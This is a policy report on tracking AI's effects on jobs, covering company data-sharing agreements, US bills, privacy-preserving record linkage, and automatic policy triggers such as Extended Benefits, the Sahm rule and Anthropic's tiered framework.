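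The signatories are also a poor sample of British employers. Nearly half sell software, cloud computing, consulting or training, and none is a supermarket, restaurant chain or care provider. They agreed to review progress after six months, which falls on 8 December 2026. The review would be a good time to adopt a common template, because the 37 firms' accounts can't be combined into a dataset if each firm describes AI in its own way.

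According to the UK government, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI committed in a separate joint statement to "close collaboration" and to sharing insights on AI use across the economy, including by building on data they have already published. The government promised to set up a working group with them by the end of June. The statement specifies no dataset, format or schedule, so Anthropic and Microsoft could arguably comply by pointing to the usage figures they already release.

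Because the four companies have different mixes of users, their combined data could still show what no single company's data can. If all four sorted their records into the same task categories for the same months, the AI Economics Institute could check whether a rise in automated bookkeeping, for example, appeared in all four companies' products or only one. The institute plans to explore access to private usage data and ways to link them to public records, but it has not announced that it has obtained any.

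### The American memoranda

Keith Sonderling, the acting US Labor Secretary, told Axios in August 2026 that his department had signed memoranda of understanding with many technology companies. He named OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon among those sharing data on how businesses use AI and where they expect adoption to go. Such memoranda usually record intentions and don't bind either side. He did not list headcount or hiring among the subjects covered, though Amazon could supply data on both AI use and employment, since it sells AI services and employs more than a million people.

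Taylor Stockton, the department's chief innovation officer, told FedScoop that many of the companies it had recruited had never shared data in this way with the public or the federal government. Demand for data is also growing outside the department. Kevin Warsh, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, set up a task force in the summer to look for data sources that would give policymakers a more current view of the economy.

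The memoranda feed into the planned AI Workforce Hub. The U.S. Department of Labor lists all four companies as founding partners, along with Workday and UKG, which sell payroll and personnel software, and Ramp, which handles business payments. The list does not include Anthropic or ADP, although most of the detailed public evidence on AI use and on junior employment comes from their records.

### GovAI's proposal for the hub

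The most complete public plan for the hub comes from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. GovAI's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* bases its argument on uncertainty. Some economists expect modest effects on jobs, while several AI developers warn of large ones within one to five years, and policymakers could be unprepared either way. The proposal has four parts, which the Foundation for American Innovation's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* (2025) sets out in full. The table compares them with what the Labor Department has announced.

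| Part | What GovAI proposed | Position in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI use | Anonymised statistics from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, xAI, Meta and Google | Four are hub partners; Anthropic and xAI are not on the list |
| Jobs, pay and hiring | Agreements with ADP, LinkedIn, Revelio Labs and Indeed | LinkedIn and Indeed are hub partners; ADP and Revelio Labs are not on the list |
| Federal surveys | AI questions in the main household survey, AI spending in a yearly business survey, and continued extra questions in the fortnightly one | A bill in Congress would require better AI questions in several surveys |
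| Analysis | A small committee of independent economists who publish regular reports and forecasts | Not part of the hub's published description |

The fourth part deserves more attention. The committee would report to the department, other agencies, Congress and the public, so officials would find it harder to withhold unwelcome results. It would also give someone the job of reading the data every few months, which a portal of datasets doesn't do.

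A weakness of GovAI's plan is that it would match AI use to employment by occupation. This is quicker and less intrusive than matching by employer, because no developer has to reveal its customers. But researchers would still be comparing claims clerks with cooks, as the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues does, and a fall in clerks' employment could still reflect high interest rates. Only matching by employer would let researchers compare insurers that use AI with insurers that don't. An observatory could begin by matching by occupation and use the results to choose the industries where it should ask for more detailed data.

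### Three bills in Congress

Senators have introduced three bills that would bring in more company data. As of early December 2026, none appears to have become law. Any that haven't passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who would report | What they would report | Compulsory? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
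| Workforce Transparency Act, April 2026 | Warner and Budd | AI developers and their business customers | AI use by task, place and age group | No |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act, December 2025 | Banks and Hickenlooper | AI developers, firms that use AI and others | Anonymised data on AI adoption and use | No, except for statements in layoff notices |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, November 2025 | Warner and Hawley | Certain companies and federal agencies | Layoffs, hiring, unfilled posts and retraining due to AI | Yes |

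Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Erik Brynjolfsson all support the Workforce Transparency Act, according to Senator Mark Warner's office's *Warner, Budd Introduce Legislation to Collect Data on AI’s Impact, Guide Lawmakers* (2026). The bill poses little risk to companies. The US Congress' *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) would let them decline to take part and bar federal agencies from holding that against them. Companies that took part could not submit employer-specific data or anything their contracts keep confidential, and the Labor Department could not reveal which company had supplied which figures.

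These protections would make the data much less useful for early warning. The ban on employer-specific data rules out the insurer comparison. Companies could submit only information that was at least 91 days old, so AI usage records would arrive later than the official statistics they are meant to precede.

Hiding the sources can also make trends misleading. Suppose one company reports 300 million conversations, 10 per cent of them about programming. The next year a second company joins with 100 million, half of them about programming. The programming share in the combined data doubles from 10 to 20 per cent, though nobody has changed what they do. Readers who couldn't see which companies had joined could mistake this for a surge in AI use by programmers. The department could avoid this by calculating each trend only from companies that reported in both years.

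The bill's most useful provision for studying jobs would set up a working group to find ways to publish government employment figures that combine age and occupation. Official statistics currently provide too little of this detail to track young workers in jobs exposed to AI.

The PREPARE Act would also rely on voluntary data sharing, but it does more to address selection bias. *S3339 AI Workforce PREPARE Act 2025* (2025), in AGORA's database of AI laws and proposals, gives the text as introduced. The Labor Department would have to set common definitions, develop methods to correct for unrepresentative volunteers, and report to Congress within two years on how many companies took part and how good their data were. Each contribution would have to include a description of its gaps. The government could use the data only for statistics, not for regulatory enforcement or antitrust cases. The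 bill authorises $7 million up to 2030, which is modest for a programme meant to represent the whole workforce.

The same bill would have the Census Bureau run a pilot that tracks workers' moves between occupations, covering at least 15 occupations that the Labor Secretary would choose. The bureau could use payroll companies' data and state wage records that include job titles, and would have to publish its first figures within 18 months. Of the three bills, this one comes closest to linking the two halves of the record, because the pilot would follow what happens to displaced workers. But the bill provides no extra money for the pilot, and the bureau could drop it by publishing a report on why it would be impractical or too expensive.

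The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act is the only one of the three that would require regular reports. Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025) reports that its sponsors cited Dario Amodei's forecast of heavy losses in entry-level white-collar jobs, and that the Labor Department would have to make the information public. According to The Conference Board's *The Department of Labor and AI Data Sharing*, the department would publish quarterly reports with the underlying data.

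Like the early draft of California's SB 951, the bill would cover unfilled posts. It has the same weakness, because each company would decide for itself which effects were "substantially due to" AI. A better bill would require facts that a company can look up: how many people it employs in each job, how many it hired, and when it started using AI for which tasks. Statisticians could then estimate AI's effect using the same method for every firm.

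### Powers that statistical agencies already have

Governments could collect some of this data without a new law. The US Census Bureau can require businesses to answer its main economic surveys, though the fine for refusing is only $500 under the census law. Its fortnightly survey on AI is voluntary, and few businesses respond. Federal law requires employers to answer the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of workplace injuries but not its surveys of jobs, although a few states make some of those compulsory.

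It therefore matters that the Annual Integrated Economic Survey, the yearly survey to which GovAI would add AI spending, is compulsory. It would give a much more reliable picture of which firms pay for AI than the faster voluntary survey. Because it is yearly, it can't provide an early warning, so its best use would be to check and correct the voluntary one.

Britain's ONS has stronger powers. Under a 1947 law it can require businesses to complete its trade surveys. A 2017 change in the law also lets it require medium-sized and large businesses to hand over data they already hold, if it needs the data for its statistics. In principle, the ONS could ask an AI company for British usage figures or a large employer for headcount by job title. The AI Economics Institute doesn't have this power and would have to persuade the ONS to use it. CMS reports that the government has said it won't force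 companies to share data on AI.

People are more likely to answer a survey when it is compulsory. In 2011 Canada replaced its compulsory long census form with a voluntary survey, and the response rate fell from about 94 to 69 per cent. Statistics Canada withheld results for about a quarter of communities because too few people had replied. When the form became compulsory again in 2016, the rate rose to 98 per cent. This evidence comes from households rather than firms, but the data suffered most for small groups, which are the groups an AI observatory needs to see.

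### Researchers' access under the EU's platform law

The EU's Digital Services Act gives outside researchers a legal route to data from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40, which came fully into operation in October 2025, researchers apply to a national regulator. They have to show that they are independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work and explain how they will keep the data safe. If the regulator approves, it sends the company a formal request. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes, for example because the data would expose trade secrets. Companies that break the law risk fines of up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

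The European Commission has shown that it will enforce the law. In December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Providing that access is a related duty under the same article.

LinkedIn falls under the law, and its records of job titles and hiring dates would be valuable to an observatory. But researchers can request internal data only to study "systemic risks", such as threats to elections, fundamental rights, public health, children or mental wellbeing. The law doesn't list job losses among them. Researchers probably couldn't get data to study whether AI has cut junior hiring, though they might be able to get it to study whether LinkedIn's software recommends women for worse jobs.

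The law could be much more useful for detecting social harm. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly users in the EU for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold. If the Commission designates a chatbot service, researchers could ask how often its users show signs of distress or emotional reliance, based on the researchers' own definitions. That would address the main weakness of the figures OpenAI and Anthropic have published, which is that each company chose what to count and how.

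### How to link records without exposing people or firms

In the example of the 200 insurers, an AI developer knows which ones are its customers, and a payroll company or tax authority knows whom they employ. Neither can simply give its files to the other, because the files contain personal data, and a list of customers and their usage is a trade secret. Statistical agencies have a well-tested way to solve this problem.

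The developer and the payroll company first cut down their files. The developer sends one row per business customer per month, with the customer's tax number and its number of requests in each of a few task categories, but no conversations. The payroll company sends one row per worker, with the employer's tax number, the job title, an age band and whether the person has joined or left. The observatory needs workers' names only if it wants to follow people from one employer to another.

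Next, codes replace the tax numbers. A hash function turns any input into a string of characters that can't be converted back, and the same input always gives the same string, so researchers can match the two files without seeing the original numbers. A plain hash is not safe here, though. American employers' tax numbers have nine digits, which allows only a billion possibilities, and a good graphics card can hash them all in about a second and compile a lookup table. The function therefore has to include a long secret key:

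code = H(key, tax number)

A separate linking body holds the key that converts tax numbers into codes. Each company sends it only the tax numbers and gets codes back, then sends the rest of its data to a secure research centre with the codes in place of the tax numbers. This way, neither the linking body nor the centre has both the tax numbers and the rest of the data.

The centre is needed because codes don't always hide an employer's identity. An insurer with 30,000 staff in Connecticut, for example, is recognisable under any code. The Census Bureau and the ONS run such centres. Researchers have to get their project approved, work on the centre's system and leave without copying any records. In the US, an official who deliberately discloses data collected under the main confidentiality law for statistics can face five years in prison.

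Staff then check every table before it leaves the centre. A typical rule blocks any figure based on fewer than ten workers or three employers. With only two employers, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn its rival's. Hiding one small figure is rarely enough. If a table gives 50 clerks for a state and shows 20 and 24 for two of its three cities, anyone can work out that the third has 6, so the centre has to hide another city's figure as well.

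### How much noise is too much

Adding random noise to published figures gives further protection. Under a method called differential privacy, the noise usually comes from a bell-like distribution with the scale

s = Δ / ε

Here Δ is the most that any one person or firm could change the figure, and ε sets how strong the protection is, with smaller values being stricter. The standard deviation of the noise is about 1.41 times s. If the aim is to protect individual workers in a count of 5,000 clerks, Δ is 1. With ε at 0.5, the standard deviation is about 3 clerks, which is negligible in a count of that size.

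Protecting firms requires far more noise. If the largest insurer has 200 junior clerks, Δ is 200 and the standard deviation rises to about 566 clerks. In the first case in the table above, the insurers that adopted AI cut 1,000 of their 5,000 clerks. The difference between two noisy yearly counts has a standard deviation of about 800 clerks, so even that 20 per cent fall would be too small to confirm at the usual 90 per cent confidence level. An observatory that promised companies this much secrecy would lose its ability to give early warning.

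The Census Bureau has used a gentler method for the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, its statistics from employers' wage records. It multiplies each employer's figures by a secret factor that stays the same every quarter. If an insurer's factor is 1.1 and its number of clerks falls from 200 to 160, the altered figure falls from 220 to 176. Both are falls of 20 per cent, so the altered figures preserve the trend but hide the true level. This suits early warning, where trends matter more than levels. The figures would still reveal the growth rate of a firm that is alone in its category, so the rule on minimum numbers of employers would have to stay.

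Companies can add up figures without showing them to anyone. Suppose one insurer has 300 junior clerks and another has 200. The first insurer splits 300 into two random parts, 1,250 and −950, and the second splits 200 into −400 and 600. Each sends its first part to one computer and its second part to another, run by a different organisation. The first computer's total is 850 and the second's is −350, which add up to 500, and neither computer receives an insurer's true figure. A women's employment council in Boston has used this technique to measure pay gaps across many local employers. It works well for totals agreed beforehand, but researchers can't check the records for errors or follow up a surprising result.

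None of these methods helps if the developer doesn't know who the employer is. Many people use AI at work through a personal account, and some businesses use a model through another company's cloud service. Contracts with business customers may also stop a developer from disclosing those customers' use. The observatory would do better to ask employers when they started using AI, and check their answers against the developers' records where it can.

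### Voluntary or compulsory?

Voluntary sharing can start within weeks, and companies that know their own data can suggest better measures than a legislator would. Anthropic already publishes more detail on the tasks people use AI for than any of the three bills would require. Once a law sets a minimum, some companies may stop sharing more than it requires.

The main drawback of relying on volunteers is that employers who decline to share data may differ from those who agree. Suppose 200 of 1,000 employers have cut junior hiring because of AI. If 10 per cent of these employers and 40 per cent of the others share data, the observatory will hear from 20 employers that made cuts and 320 that did not. It will report that about 6 per cent of employers have cut junior hiring, when the true figure is 20 per cent. Doubling the number of volunteers in both groups would not reduce the error. The Conference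 Board's warning about unrepresentative volunteers carries extra weight because its members are the kind of large companies the Labor Department wants to recruit.

A company can also stop sharing its data, as ADP did in 2025 when it ended the Federal Reserve's access to detailed payroll data soon after a Fed governor described the data in a speech. An observatory that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to word its findings about that company gently. If it loses a major source, it may be unable to tell whether a change in its figures comes from the economy or from the missing data.

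Compulsory reporting has drawbacks too. The Conference Board points out that even voluntary data sharing takes work from a firm's lawyers, personnel managers and engineers, and many firms don't have a list of the AI tools they use. According to CMS, some British companies already worry that a light-touch scheme will become stricter. Fear of enforcement is probably a bigger obstacle than the paperwork, since a company is less likely to describe its job cuts frankly to a government that might use the answer against it. The PREPARE Act addresses this fear well by limiting use of the data to statistical purposes, and a compulsory scheme would need that limit even more.

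Heavy-handed collection can also damage public trust. In 2018, the public learned that Statistics Canada planned to obtain the bank transactions of 500,000 people from their banks without asking the customers. The agency had a legal basis for the request, but public outcry forced it to suspend the project. Records of what people ask a chatbot are at least as private as bank transactions, so an observatory should never collect the conversations themselves.

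A sensible system would make a short list of facts compulsory and leave the rest to agreements. Large employers would report staff numbers by occupation and age band, hires, and the date and main uses of any AI they adopt. In the US, a threshold of 250 employees would exempt more than 99 per cent of firms but cover over half the workforce. A sample survey could cover smaller firms. AI developers would continue to share usage data voluntarily, at least until it was clear whether enough of them would use common categories and report on schedule.

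Governments can find out how misleading the volunteers' data are before such a law is passed. Wage records cover almost every American employer, whether or not it has joined the hub, so the Census Bureau could compare the employment of young workers at partner companies and at similar companies that stayed out. If the partners had cut fewer young staff, the observatory would know roughly how much their data understate the problem, and legislators would have evidence for making reporting compulsory.

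## Linking warnings to policy

An observatory can warn that junior hiring has fallen, but it relies on governments to act. Governments can decide in advance when they will act by adopting a policy trigger, a rule that starts or extends a policy when a named indicator crosses a set level. A complete trigger has an indicator, a threshold, a response and a condition for ending the response. The US has had a complete trigger for unemployment benefits since 1970, but the main American proposals for AI all lack at least one of these parts.

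### Extended Benefits

Most American states pay unemployment insurance for up to 26 weeks. When unemployment in a state is high, a joint federal and state programme called Extended Benefits adds 13 weeks, or in some cases 20. Its main indicator is the insured unemployment rate (IUR), which is the number of people drawing regular benefits divided by the number of workers the system covers. A state must pay the extra weeks when

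IUR ≥ 5% and IUR ≥ 1.2 × (IUR₁ + IUR₂) / 2

Here IUR is the average over the latest 13 weeks, and IUR₁ and IUR₂ are the averages for the same 13 weeks one and two years earlier. Payments stop when either condition fails, as the Hawaii Department of Labor explains. Officials don't have to find out why anyone lost a job, and legislators don't have to vote.

States can also adopt an optional trigger based on the total unemployment rate, which counts jobless people whether or not they draw benefits. The three-month average must reach 6.5 per cent and be at least 10 per cent higher than in the same months of either of the two previous years. At 8 per cent, the extension grows to 20 weeks. TalkPoverty's *What are extended benefits* gives an old count of 11 states using this option.

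Comparing unemployment with earlier years can end extra benefits while unemployment is still high. Suppose AI pushes a state's insured unemployment rate from 2 to 6 per cent and it stays there. In the first year the rate is three times the average of the previous two years, and in the second year it is one and a half times. In the third year it equals that average, so the extra benefits stop, although as many people are out of work as before.

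Arizona ran into this problem in 2011. Its unemployment rate was 9.3 per cent in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Trigger Notice No. 2011* (2011) for October, but it had paid no extended benefits since June. The rate was 94 per cent of its level a year earlier, so the state failed the comparison. Alabama, at 9.9 per cent, would have failed too, but a federal law passed in December 2010 let states look back three years instead of two (Congressional Research Service, 2011), and Alabama had used it to keep paying for 20 extra weeks. Arizona's rate was 55 per cent above its level three years earlier, so the longer look-back would have kept its benefits going too. The federal government was covering the whole cost.

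A separate flaw of the insured rate is that it counts only people on regular benefits, so it falls when they use up their 26 weeks and need an extension. In December 2020 Arizona's insured rate was 4.16 per cent, more than five times its earlier level but below the 5 per cent minimum, and the state's extended benefits ended on the 12th, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Trigger Notice No. 2020* (2020). The state's total unemployment rate was 7.4 per cent, high enough for the optional trigger. People's Policy Project's *States should activate extended benefit triggers* (2021) reported that by the following March, extended benefits were ending in many states where millions of people still couldn't find work.

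Congress has repeatedly had to make up for these faults. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* counts nine times that Congress passed temporary extensions in response to recessions or crises.

### The Sahm rule

Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, designed her rule in 2019 to start payments to households automatically at the beginning of a recession. It compares the latest three-month average of the national unemployment rate, U, with the lowest such average in the previous 12 months:

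S(t) = U(t) − min[U(t−1), …, U(t−12)]

The payments would start when S reached 0.5 percentage points, a level it had reached early in every American recession since 1970. They would total 0.7 per cent of GDP in the first year, and any later payments would depend on how unemployment changed.

In July 2024 the Sahm indicator passed 0.5, the level meant to signal a recession, although the economy was not in one. The indicator is the three-month average unemployment rate minus the lowest such average of the previous year. Unemployment was 4.0 per cent in May, 4.1 in June and 4.3 in July, an average of 4.13, and the previous year's lowest average was 3.6, so the indicator was 0.53. It fell back below 0.5 that autumn. Claudia Sahm, the economist who devised it, doubted the signal at the time because immigration had increased the number of people looking for work faster than employers were hiring,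 while layoffs stayed low. If Congress had adopted her plan to send people payments automatically when the indicator reached 0.5, the government would have sent out about $200 billion.

The rule can also miss a slow change. If unemployment rose by 0.04 points every month, S would settle at 12 × 0.04 = 0.48 and never reach the threshold. Unemployment that started at 4.0 per cent would reach 6.4 per cent after five years, with about 4 million more people out of work. A state on the same path would still be just below the 6.5 per cent that the optional Extended Benefits trigger requires. Sahm built the rule to detect recessions, which arrive quickly, but AI may affect jobs more slowly.

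### When workers have to prove the cause

Extended Benefits and the Sahm rule do not depend on the cause of unemployment. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which Congress created in 1962, workers qualified for help only if they had lost their jobs to imports. Jacob Leibenluft, a former White House budget official, tells the program's history in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026).

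Workers at first had to show that imports resulting from a trade agreement were the major cause of their job loss. In more than six years, officials received 26 petitions and approved none. Congress loosened the test in 1974, and officials certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981. The Reagan administration then took a harder line, and the approval rate fell from 81 per cent in 1980 to below 15 per cent in 1981 and 1982, as unemployment was rising.

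Even in calmer years, some investigators were much more likely than others to approve petitions from the same industry. The economist Benjamin Hyman used these differences to compare otherwise similar workers, and found that those who got Trade Adjustment Assistance training earned about $50,000 more over ten years, after giving up roughly $10,000 in income while they trained. Earlier evaluations were much less favourable. A 2012 evaluation commissioned by the Labor Department estimated a net cost to society of $53,802 per participant, though it followed people for only four years, during a deep recession.

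Hyman's method accounts better for the differences between people who do and don't get help, so the training probably worked for many who received it. But few did. Chinese imports eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s, yet from 2004 to 2006 TAA covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. Some workers waited months or years for a decision. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022.

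The pandemic was a second test. Congress created an emergency benefit for people who were out of work because of COVID-19 and not covered by ordinary unemployment insurance. Several states asked for the reason only on the first claim. In autumn 2020 the Labor Department told them they needed a reason for every week, so they had to go back and ask everyone they had paid that year. People who didn't reply counted as overpaid, even if they had never received the question, according to Evermore's 2026 brief for the National Employment Law Project, *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't*.

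Proving that AI caused a job loss would be harder than proving that imports or a virus did. An investigator can look up how many shoes the country imported, but even an employer may not know which of its jobs disappeared because of AI.

### What the AI proposals would do

In June, Anthropic (2026) published the most detailed of the AI proposals, a three-tier framework. It uses the unemployment rate as the main trigger because people understand it and the government measures it regularly.

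Tier 1, at about 5 per cent unemployment, lists measures to take now, including investment accounts for every American, training grants, and wage insurance, which temporarily tops up the pay of displaced workers who take a worse-paid job. Tier 2, at about 10 per cent, would extend unemployment insurance automatically, using the same trigger in every state. It would also give monthly payments to people who have run out of benefits and to new entrants who can't find work after a documented search. At that level Anthropic would also support regulation to manage the pace of displacement, provided it applied to every firm. Tier 3, for unemployment above historical peaks, lists options that Anthropic isn't yet ready to advocate, such as taxes on AI use and a universal basic income.

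The thresholds are high and far apart. Since 1948 the monthly US unemployment rate has reached 10 per cent only in 1982–83, 2009 and 2020, so most recessions would not have reached the tier that Anthropic labels "recession-level". A rise from 4 to 9 per cent would put about 8.5 million more people out of work and still fall short of that tier. "Historical peaks" could mean the 14.8 per cent of April 2020 or the roughly 25 per cent that economists estimate for 1933. Anthropic says governments should also watch labour force participation, underemployment, wages and labour's share of income, but gives no threshold for any of them. Temporary support would end as the job market recovered, but Anthropic gives no figure for that recovery.

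Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who ran for Congress in 2026, proposed an AI Dividend. In Bores, in *AI Is Moving Fast*, he lists three possible triggers: a sustained decline in labour force participation, falling pay in affected sectors, or a rapid rise in AI-driven productivity without matching job growth. The money would go to direct payments, training and education, and public oversight of AI. Three sources would fund it:

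- a tax on commercial AI use
- warrants in leading AI companies, which let the government buy shares at a fixed price and pay off only if the companies do extremely well
- smaller tax write-offs for AI investment that leads to less work

The funding is the cleverest part, because the warrants would bring in the most money when displacement was likely to be worst. The triggers are much less developed. Bores wants them to work without political discretion, which is impossible until someone sets numerical thresholds. Labour force participation has fallen from about 67 per cent in 2000 to about 62 per cent, largely because the population is ageing, so a badly chosen threshold could start the dividend even if AI had displaced no one. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) quotes a memo that makes the payments conditional on AI "meaningfully" displacing workers,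 which raises again the question that caused TAA to fail.

*AI Disruption Plan* (Horwitz and Moller, 2026), from the think tank Third Way, proposes a national minimum unemployment benefit, wider eligibility and automatic triggers that expand support "when layoffs spike". It doesn't define a spike or specify when the extra support would end. The proposed wage insurance would cover older workers who take lower-paid jobs "due to AI disruption", so officials would again have to decide whose loss AI had caused.

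Equitable Growth recommends raising unemployment benefits, paying them for longer and making it easier to qualify, regardless of why people are unemployed. It criticises the Extended Benefits triggers but doesn't propose a replacement, and warns that even an improved system would be inadequate if AI restructured the whole labour market.

| Trigger | Indicator | Threshold | Response | Off-switch |
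| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extended Benefits, main trigger | Insured unemployment in a state | 5%, and 20% above the average of the two previous years | 13 more weeks of benefits | Either condition fails |
| Sahm's 2019 proposal | National unemployment, three-month average | 0.5 points above its 12-month low | Payments to households | Later payments depend on unemployment |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance | Cause of each job loss | Officials' judgement | Income support and training | Time limits for each worker |
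| Anthropic, Tier 2 | National unemployment | About 10% | Longer benefits, payments to people without them, rules on pace | Recovery, with no figure |
| Anthropic, Tier 3 | National unemployment | Above historical peaks, with no figure | Long-term income support, new taxes | Missing |
| Bores | Participation, wages, or productivity without job growth | Missing | Payments, training, oversight of AI | Missing |
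| Horwitz and Moller | Layoffs | A "spike", with no figure | Wider and longer benefits | Missing |
| Equitable Growth | Missing | Missing | Higher, longer and wider benefits | Missing |

The joint task force of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) and Nvidia endorsed the general idea in December. SCSP's *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans* recommends setting measurable thresholds in advance and scaling support to need.

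### A hiring slowdown that leaves unemployment flat

Suppose that over two years American employers hire 400,000 fewer young people into office jobs exposed to AI, and dismiss nobody. Of those young people, 250,000 take other work such as waiting tables, 100,000 go back to university, and 50,000 keep looking. In a labour force of 170 million, this raises the unemployment rate from 4.0 to 4.03 per cent, which the government publishes as 4.0.

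| Trigger | What happens to its indicator | Does it fire? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extended Benefits | No rise in claims, since nobody has lost a job | No |
| Sahm rule | Up 0.03 points, against 0.5 | No |
| A version of Trade Adjustment Assistance for AI | No lost job to petition about | No |
| Anthropic, Tier 2 | 4.0%, against about 10% | No |
| Bores, participation | Down about 0.04 points | Not at any sensible threshold |
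| Bores, wages | Little change, if pay behaves as it has in payroll records | Probably not |
| Bores, productivity | Up by 0.25% at most | Probably not |
| Horwitz and Moller | No change in layoffs | No |

An observatory with payroll data would detect it. If 5 million people aged 22 to 25 held such jobs at the start, 400,000 fewer would be a fall of 8 per cent, smaller than the 11 per cent fall that Brynjolfsson and colleagues have already measured. So the observatory would issue its warning and no policy would follow, which is roughly the situation in the United States in December 2026.

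Anthropic has proposed payments for new entrants who can't find work. These would suit the 50,000 young people who keep looking, but Anthropic put the payments in the tier that starts at 10 per cent unemployment. Ordinary unemployment insurance excludes these young people because they haven't worked enough to qualify.

A trigger for this case would need an indicator that moves, such as the ratio of workers aged 22 to 25 to workers aged 35 to 49 in about 20 exposed occupations chosen in advance. Comparing ages within the same occupations would cancel out any fall in demand that affected both groups equally. If the ratio stayed at least 10 per cent below a fixed baseline for six months in payroll records, and the household survey also showed fewer young people starting these jobs, the government would subsidise trainee posts and pay a benefit to graduates who had searched for work for three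 months. Both measures would end once the ratio had stayed within 5 per cent of the baseline for six months, or after three years unless legislators renewed them. Ending the support at 5 instead of 10 per cent would prevent it from starting and stopping every few months, and a fixed baseline would avoid the look-back problem that cut off Arizona.

The subsidy would cost a lot for each job it added. If employers were going to hire 1 million trainees anyway and a $5,000 subsidy per trainee led them to hire 50,000 more, the government would spend $5.25 billion, or $105,000 for each extra job. The graduate benefit would cost far less because it would go only to people still looking for work.

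### Whether AI needs its own programme

Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab makes a strong short case against linking warnings to policy in The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*. She argues that nobody knows which workers AI will displace. A decade ago the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton suggested that hospitals should stop training radiologists, and radiology is now more popular than ever. A subsidy for displaced radiologists would have gone to people who didn't need it. Unemployment insurance already exists in all 50 states and pays people whether or not AI caused their job loss, so she would repair it instead of trying to predict who will need help.

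Leibenluft argues that it would also be perverse to give someone who loses a well-paid job to AI much more than a low-wage worker laid off for another reason. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* warns that a separate programme for workers displaced by AI would depend on Congress renewing it, and that its eligibility rules would be difficult to set. Evermore adds that states had to build the pandemic programmes on failing computer systems, and that by May 2020 criminals were flooding the programmes with false claims.

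The first and best argument for AI-specific triggers is that the general system misses some of the people affected. The clearest evidence of harm so far concerns young people who were never hired, but unemployment insurance was built for people who have lost a job. It also replaces only part of a wage for a few months, which suits a worker whose industry will recover, but a translator whose occupation is disappearing needs longer support and probably a new occupation. Another argument is that revenue from a tax on AI use or a stake in AI companies would grow along with the problem. Targeted help may also keep a useful technology politically acceptable. Leibenluft cites research by the political scientist Yotam Margalit, who found that voters punished the president's party more for jobs lost to foreign competition where officials had rejected more TAA applications.

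Much of the disagreement is about whether the right response to job losses depends on their cause. The cause mostly doesn't matter for income support, because people who lose their jobs still have to pay rent. But it does matter for retraining. If junior programming jobs have vanished because interest rates are high, they may return, and moving people out of programming would be a mistake. Slowing the use of AI, as Anthropic's second tier allows, is justified only if AI is responsible.

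So a government could improve unemployment insurance now without settling the attribution question, and keep AI-specific measures for cases where an observatory has good evidence about a whole occupation. Leibenluft suggests something similar, with a higher floor for all displaced workers and extra help as a supplement. Where the extra help is targeted, everyone in a high-risk occupation could qualify automatically when they lose a job. That would include some people whom AI didn't displace, which he considers worth accepting because TAA focused on screening out ineligible workers. Researchers would have to establish the cause once for claims clerks as a group, so no individual clerk would have to prove it. But payments that start with job loss still wouldn't reach the graduates.

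### Gaming the indicators

An indicator becomes less reliable once money depends on it. American states normally pay half the cost of Extended Benefits, and they write many of the rules that determine the insured unemployment rate. Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina pay regular benefits for no more than 12 weeks, according to Equitable Growth. A state that cuts its limit from 26 weeks to 12 removes everyone in weeks 13 to 26 from the count, so its insured rate falls without anyone finding work. Even if the state made the cut only to save money, it becomes less likely to trigger Extended Benefits.

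Employers could distort a trigger too. If announced AI layoffs set off a tax on AI, companies would stop mentioning AI. Job adverts are cheap to post and much easier to fake than payroll records, so an industry that wanted to avoid a levy could keep its vacancy count up without hiring.

Governments can interfere most easily. The Reagan administration's approval rates for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) show how much officials can change a programme just by reading its rules differently. Such interference would be easier to spot if a statistical agency produced the indicator on a published schedule and a second source confirmed it.

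A sliding scale would weaken the incentive to keep a figure just under a threshold. A state might pay one extra week of benefits for every 0.1 points of unemployment above 5 per cent, instead of 13 extra weeks at a single threshold. Reporting a rate 0.1 points lower would then save the state one week of payments per person instead of 13.

### Late and missing data

Averaging makes a trigger steadier but slower. Suppose a state's unemployment rate jumps from 4 to 8 per cent in June and stays there. The three-month average is 5.3 per cent in June and 6.7 per cent in July, which is above the 6.5 per cent required by the optional Extended Benefits trigger. The July figure comes out in late August, and extended payments begin in September. A worker laid off in early June would still be receiving regular benefits then in a state that provides 26 weeks of them, but would already have run out in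 a state that provides 12.

A revised figure may later show that the trigger should not have fired. The rule should use the first published figure and never require repayment. Evermore reports that from October 2020, while the pandemic programmes were still running, states told some people to repay correctly paid benefits because an administrative detail was wrong.

A trigger should also specify what happens when a figure is missing. October 2025 has no unemployment rate, so nobody could calculate the Sahm rule as written for that month or the next two. The trigger could name a substitute in advance, such as the average of the months on either side.

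### Automatic or advisory

An automatic trigger starts a policy without a further decision, as in the Extended Benefits program. An advisory trigger requires someone to consider acting. Most of what observatories publish today is weaker than either kind of trigger because nobody has to respond to it.

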